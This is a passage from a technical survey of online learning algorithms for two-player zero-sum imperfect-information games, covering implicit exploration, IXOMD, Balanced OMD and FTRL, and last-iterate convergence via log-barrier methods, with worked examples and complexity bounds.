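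The regret bound covers only the learned policies, but the player follows the sampling policy in half of the episodes. Uniform sampling in the small game has an expected loss of about 0.54 against the opponent's original policy, compared with 0.15 for the best response. The player therefore loses about 0.39 more than necessary in each sampling episode, or about 390 over a thousand rounds, even if the learned policy is perfect for most of that time. The player's actual regret grows in proportion to T. Bai and colleagues make the same point about Balanced CFR, and put the word "regret" in quotation marks when they state its bound.

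These losses don't matter when a program plays against itself to compute an equilibrium, but a player facing a real opponent would incur them in every sampling episode.

The sampling policy that is best in the worst case may also be a poor choice for a particular game. Fiegel and colleagues suggest restarting the algorithm from time to time with the current average policy as the new sampling policy. Restarting would collect more data on the parts of the tree that good play reaches, but the sampling probabilities of bad actions could become very small again.

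### A comparison policy that explores

Exploration can increase a player's losses because it forces them to use actions they believe are bad. It can add very little regret, however, when regret is measured relative to a policy that already uses every action. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Best of Both Worlds*, consider a player who has a safe policy, such as an equilibrium policy, but would also like to exploit a weak opponent. The player wants regret of at most a constant relative to the safe policy and about √T relative to the best policy in hindsight. In a symmetric zero-sum game, where an equilibrium policy never loses on average, this player would risk losing only a constant amount and could win an amount proportional to T.

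For matrix games, they achieve this if the safe policy gives every action probability at least δ > 0. The expected regret is then at most 1 relative to the safe policy and, up to logarithmic factors, of order √T/δ relative to the best policy. They also prove that the factor 1/δ is unavoidable.

Suppose the gambler's safe policy always picks red, which has a loss of 0.3, while blue has a loss of 0.6. Each time the gambler tries blue, their regret relative to this policy grows by 0.3. To keep that regret below 1, they can try blue only about three times on average, however long they play. If blue later became the better machine, they would probably never notice. Lattimore proved in 2015 that no algorithm can guarantee constant regret relative to a single action and sublinear regret relative to all others. But if the safe policy picks blue 10% of the time, the gambler can do the same without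 adding to their regret relative to it, and learn about blue from those rounds.

The algorithm mixes a policy learned by mirror descent, with weight α, and the safe policy, with weight 1 − α. It starts with a tiny α, then doubles it and restarts the learner whenever another policy would have done much better than the safe one, according to the estimated losses. As long as the safe policy keeps a constant share of the mixture, every action has probability at least a constant times δ, so the importance-sampling estimates stay below a constant times 1/δ.

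The doubling also explains why the regret relative to the safe policy can stay below 1. In phase k, the player's estimated loss exceeds that of the safe policy by at most 2^(k−1). When the algorithm ends a phase, the player is ahead of the safe policy by at least that amount. In the fourth phase, for example, the player can fall behind by at most 8, but has gained at least 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 in the first three. If α reaches 1, the safe policy has no weight, and the player continues with ordinary Exp3.

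Rock-paper-scissors meets the condition with δ = 1/3. If an equilibrium policy gives some actions probability zero, Müller and colleagues suggest running the algorithm on the remaining actions only. The player still risks at most a constant amount, but can exploit only mistakes to which one of the remaining actions is a good response. Müller and colleagues extend the approach to extensive-form games, where this restriction can leave the player with nothing to learn. In the small game, for example, the equilibrium policy uses only L, then r at x2 and l at x3, so removing the other actions leaves a single plan.

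## Accepting some bias to limit the size of estimates

Exploration keeps estimates small by making the player choose actions that look bad. The player can instead leave the policy as it is and change the estimate, by adding a small positive constant γ to the denominator:

g̃(x,a) = ℓ / (μ(x,a) + γ) if the player reaches x and chooses a, and 0 otherwise.

If losses lie between 0 and 1, this estimate can't exceed 1/γ, however rare the action is. In *Explore no more* (2015), Neu credits the idea to a 2014 paper he wrote with Kocák, Valko and Munos about learners who also see the losses of some actions they didn't choose. They called it implicit exploration.

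### How large the bias is

The player still visits (x,a) with the same probability, but μ(x,a) no longer cancels completely. The mean is

E[g̃(x,a)] = g(x,a) · μ(x,a) / (μ(x,a) + γ),

so the bias is −g(x,a) · γ / (μ(x,a) + γ). Since losses aren't negative, the estimate is never too high on average. An action that the player often chooses loses little of its true value, while an action whose entry equals γ loses half. The table shows the four nonzero gradient entries of the small game with γ = 0.05.

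| Sequence | Player's entry | True gradient entry | Mean with γ | Estimate when it occurs, without and with γ | Second moment, without and with γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x1, R) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1 and 0.91 | 0.5 and 0.41 |
| (x2, l) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 10 and 6.67 | 6 and 2.67 |
| (x2, r) | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.625 and 0.56 | 0.09 and 0.07 |
| (x3, r) | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 4 and 3.33 | 1.6 and 1.11 |

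For l at x2, the variance falls from 5.64 to 2.51. The bias of 0.2 adds only its square, 0.04, to the mean squared error, which still falls by more than half, to 2.55.

Lower estimates make rare actions look better than they are, so the player tries them more often. If the player reduces the probability of l at x2 from 0.2 to 0.02, the mean estimate falls from 0.4 to 0.1, which is lower than the mean for r. Mirror descent then tends to raise the probability of l again, although l is the worse action. With these numbers, the two means are equal when the probability of l is about 3%. Algorithms use a much smaller γ in long runs, so the means are equal at a lower probability.

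The constant has the opposite effect on rewards, because it makes rare actions look worse. A player who receives rewards should therefore convert them to losses first. Exp3.P, an earlier algorithm by Auer and colleagues, works with rewards and adds a bonus to each estimate, with larger bonuses for rarer actions.

### Guarantees for individual runs

Exp3 with unbiased estimates has low pseudoregret, but a single run can go badly. If the estimates make the best action look much worse than it is, the player avoids that action and collects little evidence to correct the mistake.

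Suppose the gambler picks red, the better machine, with probability 0.001 in each of 1,000 rounds. Red's loss is 0.3 per round, so its true total is 300, while blue's is 600. Each time the gambler picks red, the unbiased estimate adds 300 to red's total. In 26% of runs they pick red at least twice, and red then looks at least as bad as blue. With γ = 0.01, each pick adds about 27. Red's estimated total then exceeds 300 only if the gambler picks it at least 12 times, which happens in fewer than one run in a billion.

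Neu turns this into a general bound with a short proof. Here ℓ̂ is the unbiased estimate of an action's loss ℓ, and ℓ̃ is the estimate with γ.

1. For losses between 0 and 1, 2γℓ̃ is at most log(1 + 2γℓ̂). For l at x2, for example, the two sides are 0.667 and 0.693.
2. Therefore, exp(2γℓ̃) is at most 1 + 2γℓ̂. The mean of the latter is at most 1 + 2γℓ, which is at most exp(2γℓ).
3. Multiplying exp(2γ(ℓ̃ − ℓ)) over all rounds therefore gives a product with a mean of at most 1. A non-negative quantity with such a mean exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ.

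Taking logarithms shows that the total overestimate of an action's loss exceeds log(1/δ) / (2γ) with probability at most δ. This limit doesn't grow with the number of rounds.

This bias makes the estimated loss of the player's own policy fall short of the observed loss in each round by γ times the sum of the estimates. After L, u, l in the small game, the estimated loss is 0.1 × 6.67 = 0.67, although the player lost 1, so the shortfall is 0.05 × 6.67 = 0.33. Over T rounds with K actions, the total shortfall is at most roughly γKT. A larger γ increases the shortfall but tightens the limit on overestimates, and a γ of order 1/√T keeps both at order √T.

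Neu's algorithm, Exp3-IX, is Exp3 with these estimates and a learning rate of 2γ. For two machines and 10,000 rounds, its regret is at most about 1,610 in 99% of runs, or about 920 if the gambler tunes γ for that confidence level. The corresponding bound on Exp3's pseudoregret was 167. Before this result, methods with high-probability guarantees made the learner pick actions uniformly at random in about √(KT) rounds or more, and many researchers thought this was unavoidable.

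The same choice of parameters prevents a single large estimate from suddenly collapsing an action's probability. No estimate exceeds 1/γ, so a single loss multiplies the probability by at least exp(−2), or about 0.14, before rescaling.

### IXOMD

Kozuno and colleagues extended implicit exploration to game trees with IXOMD (implicit exploration online mirror descent). The player starts by giving every action at an information set equal probability, then repeats four steps.

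1. Play an episode with the current policy.
2. At each step on the path, divide the loss by μ(x,a) + γ to get the estimate g̃.
3. Go back from the last step to the first, and calculate Z = 1 − p + p · exp(−ηg̃) · Z′ at each one. Here p is the probability of the chosen action at that information set, and Z′ is the value of Z from the following step, or 1 after the last step.
4. Multiply the chosen action's probability by exp(−ηg̃) · Z′, then divide all the probabilities at that information set by Z.

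Suppose the player sees L, u, l in the small game, with γ = 0.05 and η = 0.1. The estimate at x2 is 6.67, and exp(−0.667) is about 0.51. This gives Z = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.51 = 0.90, and the probability of l falls from 0.2 to 0.114. With the unbiased estimate of 10, it would have fallen to 0.084. L has no immediate loss, but the update at x1 multiplies its weight by 0.90 to account for the later loss, so the probability of L falls from 0.5 to 0.474. The policy at x3 stays the same.

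These steps give the exact mirror descent update for the dilated entropy. They take time proportional to H · A, where H is the number of steps in an episode and A is the number of actions at each information set.

The players also need the average of their policies. Recalculating it at every information set after each episode would take time proportional to the size of the whole tree. Kozuno and colleagues instead keep a running total for each sequence and update it only when the player returns to its information set. This works because the action probabilities there haven't changed since the last visit. For example, if the entries for L have added up to 40 since then and l at x2 has had probability 0.2, the player adds 8 to the total for l and 32 to the total for r. After the last episode, one pass over the visited information sets completes the average.

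IXOMD doesn't need a list of information sets in advance. The player only has to find out which actions are available at each set they reach, and uses T, H and A to choose γ and η.

Let X be the number of the player's information sets. With high probability, IXOMD's regret is of order X√(AT), up to logarithms and factors that depend on H. This holds even if an adversary changes the opponent's policy and the game itself between episodes. The proof bounds two effects of the estimates. Underestimating the player's own losses adds at most γTXA to the regret, apart from random fluctuations of order H√T. Overestimating the losses of the best fixed policy adds at most Xι/(2γ), where ι is a logarithmic factor. The γ that minimizes the sum of these two bounds makes each equal to X√(ATι/2).

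If both players use IXOMD, they reach an exploitability gap of ε after about (X²A + Y²B)/ε² episodes. Doubling the number of information sets therefore quadruples the bound. Kozuno and colleagues conjectured that regret of order √(XAT) was possible, which would make the bound linear in the number of information sets.

### Balanced OMD

Bai and colleagues achieved this with Balanced OMD, which changes both the estimate and the distance in IXOMD. Both changes use μ*(x,a), the entry for (x,a) in the balanced exploration policy for that layer of the tree. The player never follows this policy and uses it only in the calculations. The estimate becomes

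g̃(x,a) = ℓ / (μ(x,a) + γμ*(x,a)),

and the distance between a new policy μ and the old policy μ′ becomes

Σ (μ(x,a) / μ*(x,a)) · log(μ(a|x) / μ′(a|x)),

where μ(a|x) is the probability of a at x. The ordinary dilated entropy gives the same formula without the division by μ*(x,a).

In the earlier example with "narrow" and "wide", μ* is 0.05 after narrow and 0.45 after wide. The player therefore adds nine times as much to the denominator after wide and uses a learning rate nine times as high. This makes sense because the opponent can choose only one of the nine replies to wide in each episode, so the gradient entries at those nine sets are smaller on average than the entries at the single set after narrow.

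The improvement comes from bounding the same two terms as in the proof of IXOMD. The added constants lower the estimated loss by at most γ times the loss of the balanced policy in each layer, so the total is at most γHT instead of γTXA. The limit on overestimates at (x,a) becomes ι/(2γμ*(x,a)). By the balancing property from the previous section, the sum of these limits, weighted by the best fixed policy's entries, is XAι/(2γ). With the best γ, each bound is √(HXATι/2), which is proportional to √X rather than X.

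Bai and colleagues prove that, with high probability, regret is at most of order √(H³XAT), up to logarithms. Two players need about H³(XA + YB)/ε² episodes to reach a gap of ε. Ignoring factors that depend on H, this is about a thousandth of the number of episodes IXOMD's bound requires when each player has 1,000 information sets.

No algorithm can improve on the dependence on XA + YB. For any learning method, Bai and colleagues construct a game in which the expected gap is at least ε unless the method plays at least a constant times (XA + YB)/ε² episodes. In the hard game for one player, that player makes H decisions with A actions each and receives a reward only at the end. Each of the A^H paths has its own average reward, and playing one path gives no information about the others. With two actions and ten decisions, learning this game is as hard as finding the best of 1,024 slot machines.

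### Adapting to the tree

The bound for Balanced OMD still contained a factor of H³. In *Adapting to game trees in zero-sum imperfect information games*, Fiegel and colleagues found the best possible dependence on H when the number of actions can vary between information sets. In their hard game, the player chooses one of K actions at the first step and then receives the same reward H times. Rewards can add up to H, so regret is of order H√(KT). The tree has about KH actions in total, including dummy actions, so the regret is of the order of the square root of the product of H, the total number of actions, and T.

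Balanced FTRL matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. It applies follow the regularized leader to estimates with implicit exploration, and balances them using an imaginary opponent who picks the next information set with probability proportional to the number of actions in its subtree. Each of the nine sets after wide therefore has probability 1/9, and the single set after narrow has probability 1. Multiplying these probabilities by the player's sequence-form entries gives a probability distribution over each layer, and the regularizer is the entropy of that distribution. The constant in each estimate's denominator is γ divided by the imaginary opponent's probability, so it is again nine times as large after wide as after narrow.

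Unlike Balanced FTRL, Adaptive FTRL doesn't need to know the whole tree of information sets before the first episode, because it replaces Balanced FTRL's imaginary opponent with estimates of what the real one does. Each time the player chooses a at x, the algorithm adds 1 / (μ(x,a) + the current constant) to a running total. This total estimates how many times chance and the opponent would have led to x if the player had always played to reach it. As the total grows, the learning rate and the constant at x shrink.

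If the opponent always gives the same reply to wide, the total for that information set grows about as fast as the total after narrow. Adaptive FTRL then treats the two alike, whereas Balanced FTRL still allows for all nine replies. Not knowing the tree increases the number of episodes needed by a factor of H. Adaptive FTRL also uses the total number of actions to set its parameters, but the player can start with a guess and double it when it proves too low.

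| Algorithm | Episodes for a gap of ε, up to logarithms | Must know the tree in advance |
|---|---|---|
| IXOMD | H²(X²A + Y²B)/ε² | no |
| Balanced CFR | H⁴(XA + YB)/ε² | yes |
| Balanced OMD | H³(XA + YB)/ε² | yes |
| Balanced FTRL | H(XA + YB)/ε² | yes |
| Adaptive FTRL | H²(XA + YB)/ε² | no |
| Lower bound | H(XA + YB)/ε² | |

If the number of actions varies, XA and YB stand for each player's total number of actions. If it is constant, the lower bound has no factor of H, and Balanced FTRL can match that bound too by using different parameters at each depth.

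In experiments, these differences almost disappeared. Fiegel and colleagues compared IXOMD, Balanced OMD and their own two algorithms on Kuhn poker (12 actions in total for each player), Leduc poker (1,092) and Liar's Dice (24,570). Adaptive FTRL did slightly worse than the others. A modified version, whose learning rates start lower and fall more slowly, did slightly better on average but has no tight guarantee.

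The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each algorithm and game, because the rates from the theorems were far too small. They also set γ to a twentieth of the learning rate, whereas the theorem for Balanced FTRL sets it to more than half the learning rate. The bias was therefore much weaker than in the theory, and the experiments can't show whether it helped because they didn't include a comparison at γ = 0.

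### Whether estimates have to be unbiased

IXOMD and its successors learn at a near-optimal rate with biased estimates, so unbiasedness isn't necessary for that rate. A regret bound requires only that the estimates don't greatly understate the value of the best fixed policy or greatly overstate the value of the player's own policies. Total errors of order √T are harmless because regret is already of that order.

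However, the bias has to shrink as the number of episodes T grows. If γ stayed at 0.05 in the small game, mirror descent would keep raising the probability of l whenever it became small, and the extra losses would grow in proportion to T. The algorithms therefore use a γ of order 1/√T, or 1/√t in episode t if the player doesn't know T.

The bias must also come from a small change to an otherwise correct estimate. If a player divides only by the probability of l at x2 and forgets the probability of L, the mean is also too low, but no choice of γ corrects this. The constants in Maiti and colleagues' total-loss method work for the same reason, because without them the estimates would compare all plans correctly on average. The constants replace the fixed exploring distribution used in earlier methods. The method has a high-probability bound of order √(|Z| T log N), compared with |Z|²√T for the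 previous best bound for an efficient algorithm.

Exactly unbiased estimates are still useful for measuring losses. If both policies stay fixed as the player collects more episodes, the average of the unbiased estimates for l at x2 approaches 0.6, whereas the average with γ = 0.05 approaches 0.4.

Algorithms can also get high-probability guarantees with unbiased estimates. Balanced CFR does this with a separate sampling policy, and the 2026 algorithm of Fiegel and colleagues does it with the log-barrier.

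Another recent algorithm, TrackEFG, follows Balanced OMD but leaves out the constant in the denominator. Pasteris and colleagues designed it for opponents whose behavior changes over time. They compare the player with a sequence of K policies, each of which may be best for part of the run, and bound the expected regret by about √K · √(HXAT) if the player chooses the parameters for the right K. With K = 1, this matches the rate of Balanced FTRL, but the bound holds only in expectation and only against an oblivious opponent. *Differential Privacy in the Extensive-Form Bandit Problem* also treats this rate as already achieved and adds the requirement of protecting each user's data.

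The regularizers in all these mirror descent and regularized-leader algorithms keep every action's probability positive in the learned policies. Neu's limit on overestimates would hold even for an action with probability zero, because its estimate is always 0 and so never too high. The regret proof still requires positive probabilities so that the distance from the starting policy to the best fixed policy is finite.

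IXOMD sets no minimum probability, so an action that has been bad for a long time can become extremely rare. This is a problem if the opponent changes and the action becomes good. After each episode, TrackEFG therefore mixes a small share of uniform play into the policy at every information set on the path. For 10,000 episodes and K = 4, the recommended share is 0.0004, so at an information set with two actions, each action keeps a probability of at least 0.0002.

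## Convergence of the policies actually played

Low regret brings the players' average policies close to an equilibrium, but the policies they actually play may keep circling it. Averaging is also difficult when a neural network represents the policy, because averaging the weights of several networks doesn't average their policies. Researchers have therefore looked for learning rules whose last iterate converges.

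A convergence guarantee for the policies actually played has to cover every episode. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* that a guarantee for the final episode alone would be trivial, because the players could use any low-regret rule for T − 1 episodes and then play their average policies in episode T.

### Why the last iterate is harder

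Last-iterate convergence is stricter than low regret because it requires good play in every episode rather than in most. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games*, give the example of upper-confidence-bound algorithms, which have excellent regret but occasionally try a bad action to learn more about it, and so fail to converge in the last iterate even with a single player. A separate sampling policy doesn't help, because the players have to play it and it stays far from equilibrium, so the same policy must both explore and play well.

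A player may even have to explore for the other player's benefit. In *The Harder Path*, Fiegel and colleagues prove this with the two-action games mentioned earlier, in which the loss is 0 or 1. The minimizing player picks the row, and the table gives the probability that this player's loss is 1.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| Row 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The opponent's only equilibrium policy is to pick each column half the time, whatever ε is. The player's equilibrium policy is to pick row 1 with probability 0.59 if ε is 0.05, and with probability 0.43 if ε is −0.05. If the player's actual probability of picking row 1 is on the opposite side of one half from the equilibrium probability, their exploitability gap is at least |ε|/2.

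If the opponent picks column 1 with probability 1/2 + d, the average loss is 1/2 + d/3 − 2dε for row 1 and 1/2 − d/3 for row 2. The unknown ε appears only multiplied by d, so the player learns nothing about it if the opponent plays the equilibrium policy exactly (d = 0). With d = 0.1, the average loss for row 1 differs by 0.02 between the two games. With d = 0.01, the difference is only 0.002, and the player needs about a hundred times as many episodes to tell the games apart.

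Each episode gives the player evidence of order (dε)² about the sign of ε. If the opponent kept d at one half, the player could detect an ε of order T^(−1/2) after T episodes. But the gap is at least about |d|/3, so d must shrink to zero for the last iterate to converge. If d shrinks like t^(−1/4), the sum of d² over T episodes is of order √T, and the player can detect only an ε of order T^(−1/4). If d shrinks faster, the player learns even less, and if it shrinks more slowly, the opponent's policy is too far from equilibrium.

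The formal proof starts from the game with ε = 0. In episode T, the player's probability of row 1 is at most 1/2 or at least 1/2, and one of these events has probability at least 1/2. Fiegel and colleagues then switch to the game, ε or −ε, in which that event is a mistake. If ε is small enough, the player has too little evidence to tell this game from the original, so the mistake still occurs with probability at least about 1/4.

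The proof holds even if the opponent knows everything about the game and the players share random numbers from the start. It only requires that the player never sees the opponent's actions. It also applies to extensive-form games in general, since a matrix game is a tree on which each player acts once, but it doesn't show how the rate depends on the size of the tree.

### Two rates for two criteria

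Papers quote this lower bound as either t^(−1/3) or t^(−1/4), and both are correct for different measures of the gap. The theorem uses the p-th-power mean, which is the p-th root of the average of the gap's p-th power. For p between 0 and 2, no rule can guarantee a rate better than t^(−1/(2+p)). This gives t^(−1/3) for the average gap (p = 1) and t^(−1/4) for the root mean square (p = 2). For p above 2, the bound stays at t^(−1/4).

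The criteria differ because the root mean square penalizes rare bad episodes more than the average gap does. Fiegel and colleagues show this with a method in which both players use a shared random number to decide when to explore. When exploring, the players run Exp3-IX, Neu's bandit algorithm with implicit exploration. In all other episodes, each player uses the average of the policies Exp3-IX has produced for them so far. The best exploration probability in episode t is t^(−1/3) for the average gap and t^(−1/2) for the root mean square. The table compares these two choices after a million episodes, ignoring constants and assuming a gap of 1 whenever the players explore.

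| | Explore with probability t^(−1/3) | Explore with probability t^(−1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Current exploration probability | 1% | 0.1% |
| Exploring episodes so far | 15,000 | 2,000 |
| Gap when not exploring | 0.008 | 0.022 |
| Average gap | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| Root mean square gap | 0.10 | 0.039 |

Squaring gives more weight to the exploring episodes, so the players have to explore less often and their policies improve more slowly.

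A high-probability guarantee that covers all episodes at once is even stricter, because a single exploring episode with a large gap would violate it. The players therefore have to explore a little in every episode instead of a lot in a few. Hait and colleagues give t^(−1/4) as the best rate for this criterion. The theorem in *The Harder Path* covers only power means, but its argument extends to this case. If the gap stays small throughout nearly every run, d does too, and the player collects too little evidence.

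This holds only if the guarantee covers all episodes at once. If the gap only had to be small with probability 99% in each episode separately, the players could explore in 1% of episodes forever and have a gap of order t^(−1/2) in the rest.

### From a fixed horizon to every episode

The first rates for this problem were much slower. *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2023) reached t^(−1/8) with high probability and t^(−1/6) in expectation for matrix games. The method with the shared random number reaches the best rates for power means, but it still requires the average policies, and the players must synchronize their exploration.

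The second method in *The Harder Path* avoids both. It adds a penalty of strength τ for moving away from the uniform policy, so the game has a single equilibrium, slightly different from the original. With unbiased importance-sampling estimates, the expected squared distance to this equilibrium falls like 1/(τ²t), so the root-mean-square distance falls like 1/(τ√t). The penalty adds a gap of order τ. Setting τ to order T^(−1/4) balances the two errors and gives the optimal root-mean-square rate in episode T.

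But the players have to know T in advance, and the guarantee is weaker for earlier episodes. Up to constants, the bound in episode t is T^(1/4)/√t. For T = 10,000, it is 1 in episode 100 and 0.1 in the last episode.

Fiegel and colleagues tried the obvious solution, lowering τ during learning, but couldn't prove convergence. The equilibrium of the penalized game moves as τ falls, and it can approach the original equilibrium too slowly when that equilibrium excludes some actions.

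### The log-barrier algorithm on a tree

Fiegel et al. (2026) solve this problem with the log-barrier and a different proof. Each player runs the following algorithm on their own tree, starting from the uniform policy.

1. Play an episode with the current policy μ.
2. Divide the loss at each step on the path by μ(x,a) to get the unbiased estimate ĝ. All other entries are zero.
3. Subtract τₜ/μ(x,a) from every entry, including those off the path.
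4. Take a mirror descent step with learning rate ηₜ and the log-barrier −Σ log μ(x,a) as the regularizer.

In step 2, the maximizing player uses 1 minus the loss. The term in step 3 is τₜ times the slope of the log-barrier. This perturbation is like those that Masaka and colleagues tested, but it is based on the log-barrier instead of KL divergence. It makes rare sequences look better, so the player keeps trying them.

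For example, under the original policy in the small game with τₜ = 0.01, the entry for (x2, l) after the path L, u, l is 10 − 0.01/0.1 = 9.9. The entries for L and R are −0.02, the entry for (x2, r) is −0.025, and both entries at x3 are −0.04.

The strength of the perturbation determines how much the player explores. Suppose the gambler knows that the losses are 0.3 on red and 0.6 on blue and minimizes the expected loss plus τ times the log-barrier. With τ = 0.01, they pick blue 3.2% of the time, which raises their expected loss by about 0.01 per round. With τ = 0.001, they pick blue 0.33% of the time. As τ falls, the gambler's policy approaches "always red", but the probability of blue stays positive.

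Both parameters fall over time:

- ηₜ = η · (t + T₀)^(−3/4)
- τₜ = τ · log((t + T₀)/δ) · (t + T₀)^(−1/4)

Here δ is the allowed probability of failure, and T₀ is an offset that keeps the first steps small. The players don't have to know how many episodes they will play.

### Tracking the gradient instead of the distance

The proof tracks the size of the perturbed gradient at the current policies rather than their distance to the equilibrium of the perturbed game, which moves as τₜ falls. At that equilibrium, the gradient would be zero, apart from shifts that don't affect how policies compare.

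Let wᵢ run over all the entries of both players' sequence-form policies, and let Fᵢ be the matching entries of the pseudo-gradient after the most favorable shift. The perturbed gradient has entries Fᵢ − τ/wᵢ. In the local norm of the log-barrier, its squared size is

S² = Σ wᵢ² · (Fᵢ − τ/wᵢ)² = Σ (wᵢFᵢ − τ)².

If S is at most τ, every product wᵢFᵢ lies between 0 and 2τ. With K sequences, the inner product of F with the current policies is therefore at most 2Kτ. No Fᵢ is negative, so the inner product of F with any other pair of policies is at least zero. The exploitability gap is the largest difference between these two inner products, so it is also at most 2Kτ.

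The players therefore only have to keep S below τₜ while τₜ falls. Leaving out smaller terms, the proof shows that the next value of S² is on average at most

(1 − 2ηₜτₜ) · S² + C · ηₜ²,

where C is a constant. The perturbation shrinks S², and the noise in the estimates adds to it. The two effects balance when S² is of order ηₜ/τₜ. For this to be of order τₜ², ηₜ has to be of order τₜ³, so the shrinking term ηₜτₜ is of order τₜ⁴. This term can't fall faster than 1/t, because otherwise the players would never fully correct the error they started with. The fastest possible choice is therefore τₜ of order t^(−1/4), which makes ηₜ of order t^(−3/4).

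In the first term, ĝ is unbiased, so the average step follows the true perturbed gradient, up to terms of order ηₜ². Because F is monotone, the game's contribution can't increase S², and the perturbation reduces S². If the estimates had a constant bias, the policies would settle where the biased gradient is zero, which could be far from equilibrium.

The second term relies on the log-barrier, which bounds the squared local norm of each episode's estimates by 2H, so no single episode can change S² by much. Fiegel and colleagues can therefore form an exponential quantity whose mean never increases, much as Neu does for implicit exploration, and conclude that, with probability at least 1 − δ, S stays below τₜ in every episode.

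### The theorem and its proof for trees

If both players run the algorithm with suitable parameters, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap in every episode t is at most

2Kτ · log((t + T₀)/δ) · (t + T₀)^(−1/4).

This is the best possible rate for a guarantee of this kind, up to the logarithm. The theorem requires η to be small enough and ητ to be large enough, so τ must be large, but Fiegel and colleagues don't calculate the thresholds. The thresholds depend on K and H, so the factor 2K doesn't show the full effect of the tree's size. Fiegel and colleagues expect that much smaller constants would work in practice, but the paper contains no experiments.

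The small game has K = 8, six sequences for the player and two for the opponent. Even with τ = 1, which is lower than the theorem allows, and δ = 0.01, the bound falls below 1 only after about 50 billion episodes.

The proof for matrix games fills most of the appendix, while the proof for trees is one sentence referring back to it. The supporting lemma for trees also has a one-line proof, which adds a sum over the depth. Most of the argument does carry over. For example, the step from S ≤ τ to a gap of 2Kτ uses only non-negative entries and shifts, which work the same way in the sequence form.

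However, one step needs a correction. The proof requires S to be small enough in the first episode. In a matrix game, the uniform policy ensures this because the log-barrier has the same slope for every action at that policy, so the perturbation is only a shift. This no longer holds on a tree. In the small game, the slopes at the uniform policy are −2 for L and R and −4 for the other four sequences. Even after the best shift, the player's perturbation alone contributes about 1.63τₜ to S, but the proof allows at most τₜ.

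The player can avoid this by starting from the policy that minimizes the log-barrier. In the small game, this policy chooses L with probability 5/6 and each action at x2 and x3 with probability 1/2. The perturbation is then a pure shift again, and the starting condition holds if τ is large enough. The correction doesn't affect the rate.

A bigger practical problem is the computation needed to update the whole tree after every episode. In Liar's Dice, this means updating 24,570 actions for each player, whereas IXOMD updates only the information sets on the path played.

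Fiegel and colleagues ask whether the player could update only the path and catch up on other parts of the tree when they become relevant. They also ask whether a simpler proof exists, whether other regularizers could work with a falling τₜ (perhaps without the high-probability guarantee), and whether optimistic mirror descent would be more efficient. Optimistic methods use the latest gradient as a prediction of the next one. Lee et al. (2021) proved in *Last-Iterate Convergence in Extensive-Form Games* that, with exact gradients, the last iterate of several such methods converges on trees, in some cases exponentially fast.

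### An earlier result for imperfect-information games

Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had already proved in *Learning Imperfect Information Extensive-form Games with Last-iterate Convergence under Bandit Feedback* that, for the same kind of game and the same trajectory feedback, the gap in episode k is of order k^(−1/8), up to logarithms. Earlier algorithms for these games either needed full feedback or had no guaranteed convergence rate. At a rate of k^(−1/8), halving the gap takes 256 times as many episodes, compared with 16 times at a rate of t^(−1/4).

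Zhao and colleagues use negative entropy as their regularizer, weighted by a "virtual transition" over information sets and actions. This resembles the imaginary opponent in Balanced FTRL, who assigns a probability to each information set that could come next. They chose the weights so that the player can compute an approximate update efficiently, which the log-barrier algorithm doesn't allow. They also add entropy regularization to the game to make the last iterate converge. In experiments on several games, their algorithm was competitive with the methods they compared it to. The log-barrier algorithm has the better rate on trees, but this older algorithm needs less computation per update and has some evidence that it works in practice.

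### Seeing the opponent's actions

The lower bound no longer applies if the players see each other's actions. In the game with the unknown ε, a player who picks row 1 and sees the opponent pick column 1 has a loss of 1 with probability 2/3 − ε. This probability differs by 0.1 between ε = 0.05 and ε = −0.05, even if the opponent plays the equilibrium policy exactly. The player can therefore detect an ε of order T^(−1/2) without the opponent having to explore.

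Hait and colleagues prove that this rate is possible for the last iterate in every matrix game. Their algorithm works in phases, each twice as long as the one before, so the players change their policies only about log t times in t rounds. At the start of a phase, both players estimate each entry of the matrix by averaging the losses they saw for that pair of actions in the previous phase. They then add a log-barrier for each player and play the equilibrium of the resulting game until the phase ends. With d actions per player, the gap in round t is of order d²/√t, up to logarithms, with high probability for all rounds simultaneously.

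The usual proofs for bandits don't work here. In a bandit problem, the player learns how good an action is by playing it, but in a game, comparing two actions can require playing much worse ones. In the following matrix of losses for the row player, ε is small, positive and unknown.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 | −ε |
| Row 3 | 0 | ε | 0 |

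The pair of row 3 and column 3 has a gap of only 2ε. But to find this out, the players have to play row 2 with column 3 or row 3 with column 2, and both pairs have a gap of 1 + ε.

Hait and colleagues do not need to judge every pair accurately. If an action has probability x, the error in its estimated loss is of order β/√x, where β falls like t^(−1/2). The log-barrier, with strength γ, lowers the estimated gain from switching to that action by γ/x, which is larger than the error when x is small. Together, the two terms add at most β²/(4γ) to the gap, and this bound is of order t^(−1/2) if γ is too. The log-barrier also prevents any action from becoming much more likely from one phase to the next. This is necessary because the data come from the previous policy, so an action that was rare then has a poor estimate.

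In experiments with two security games (61 × 21 and 39 × 35), this algorithm had a smaller gap over ten million rounds than five others, including the method with shared exploration from *The Harder Path* and the matrix version of the log-barrier algorithm. Hait and colleagues suspect that the factor d² is larger than necessary. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) studies the same setting.

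These results don't cover sequence-form policies. Writing a tree as a matrix with a row for each plan would make d the number of plans, which can grow exponentially with the size of the tree. The player would also have to see the opponent's whole plan. In poker, a player sees the opponent's bet but usually not the hand behind it, nor what the opponent would have done with other cards.

### Playing the running average

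Cai and colleagues take a more direct approach, in which each player runs an ordinary learning rule internally but plays the average of all the policies the rule has produced so far. The learning rule needs the gradient for the opponent's latest internal policy, which the opponent doesn't play. The player can recover this gradient because it is linear in the opponent's policy. For example, if a gradient entry is 0.4 against the opponent's first policy and 0.5 against the average of the first two, it must be 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6 against the second.

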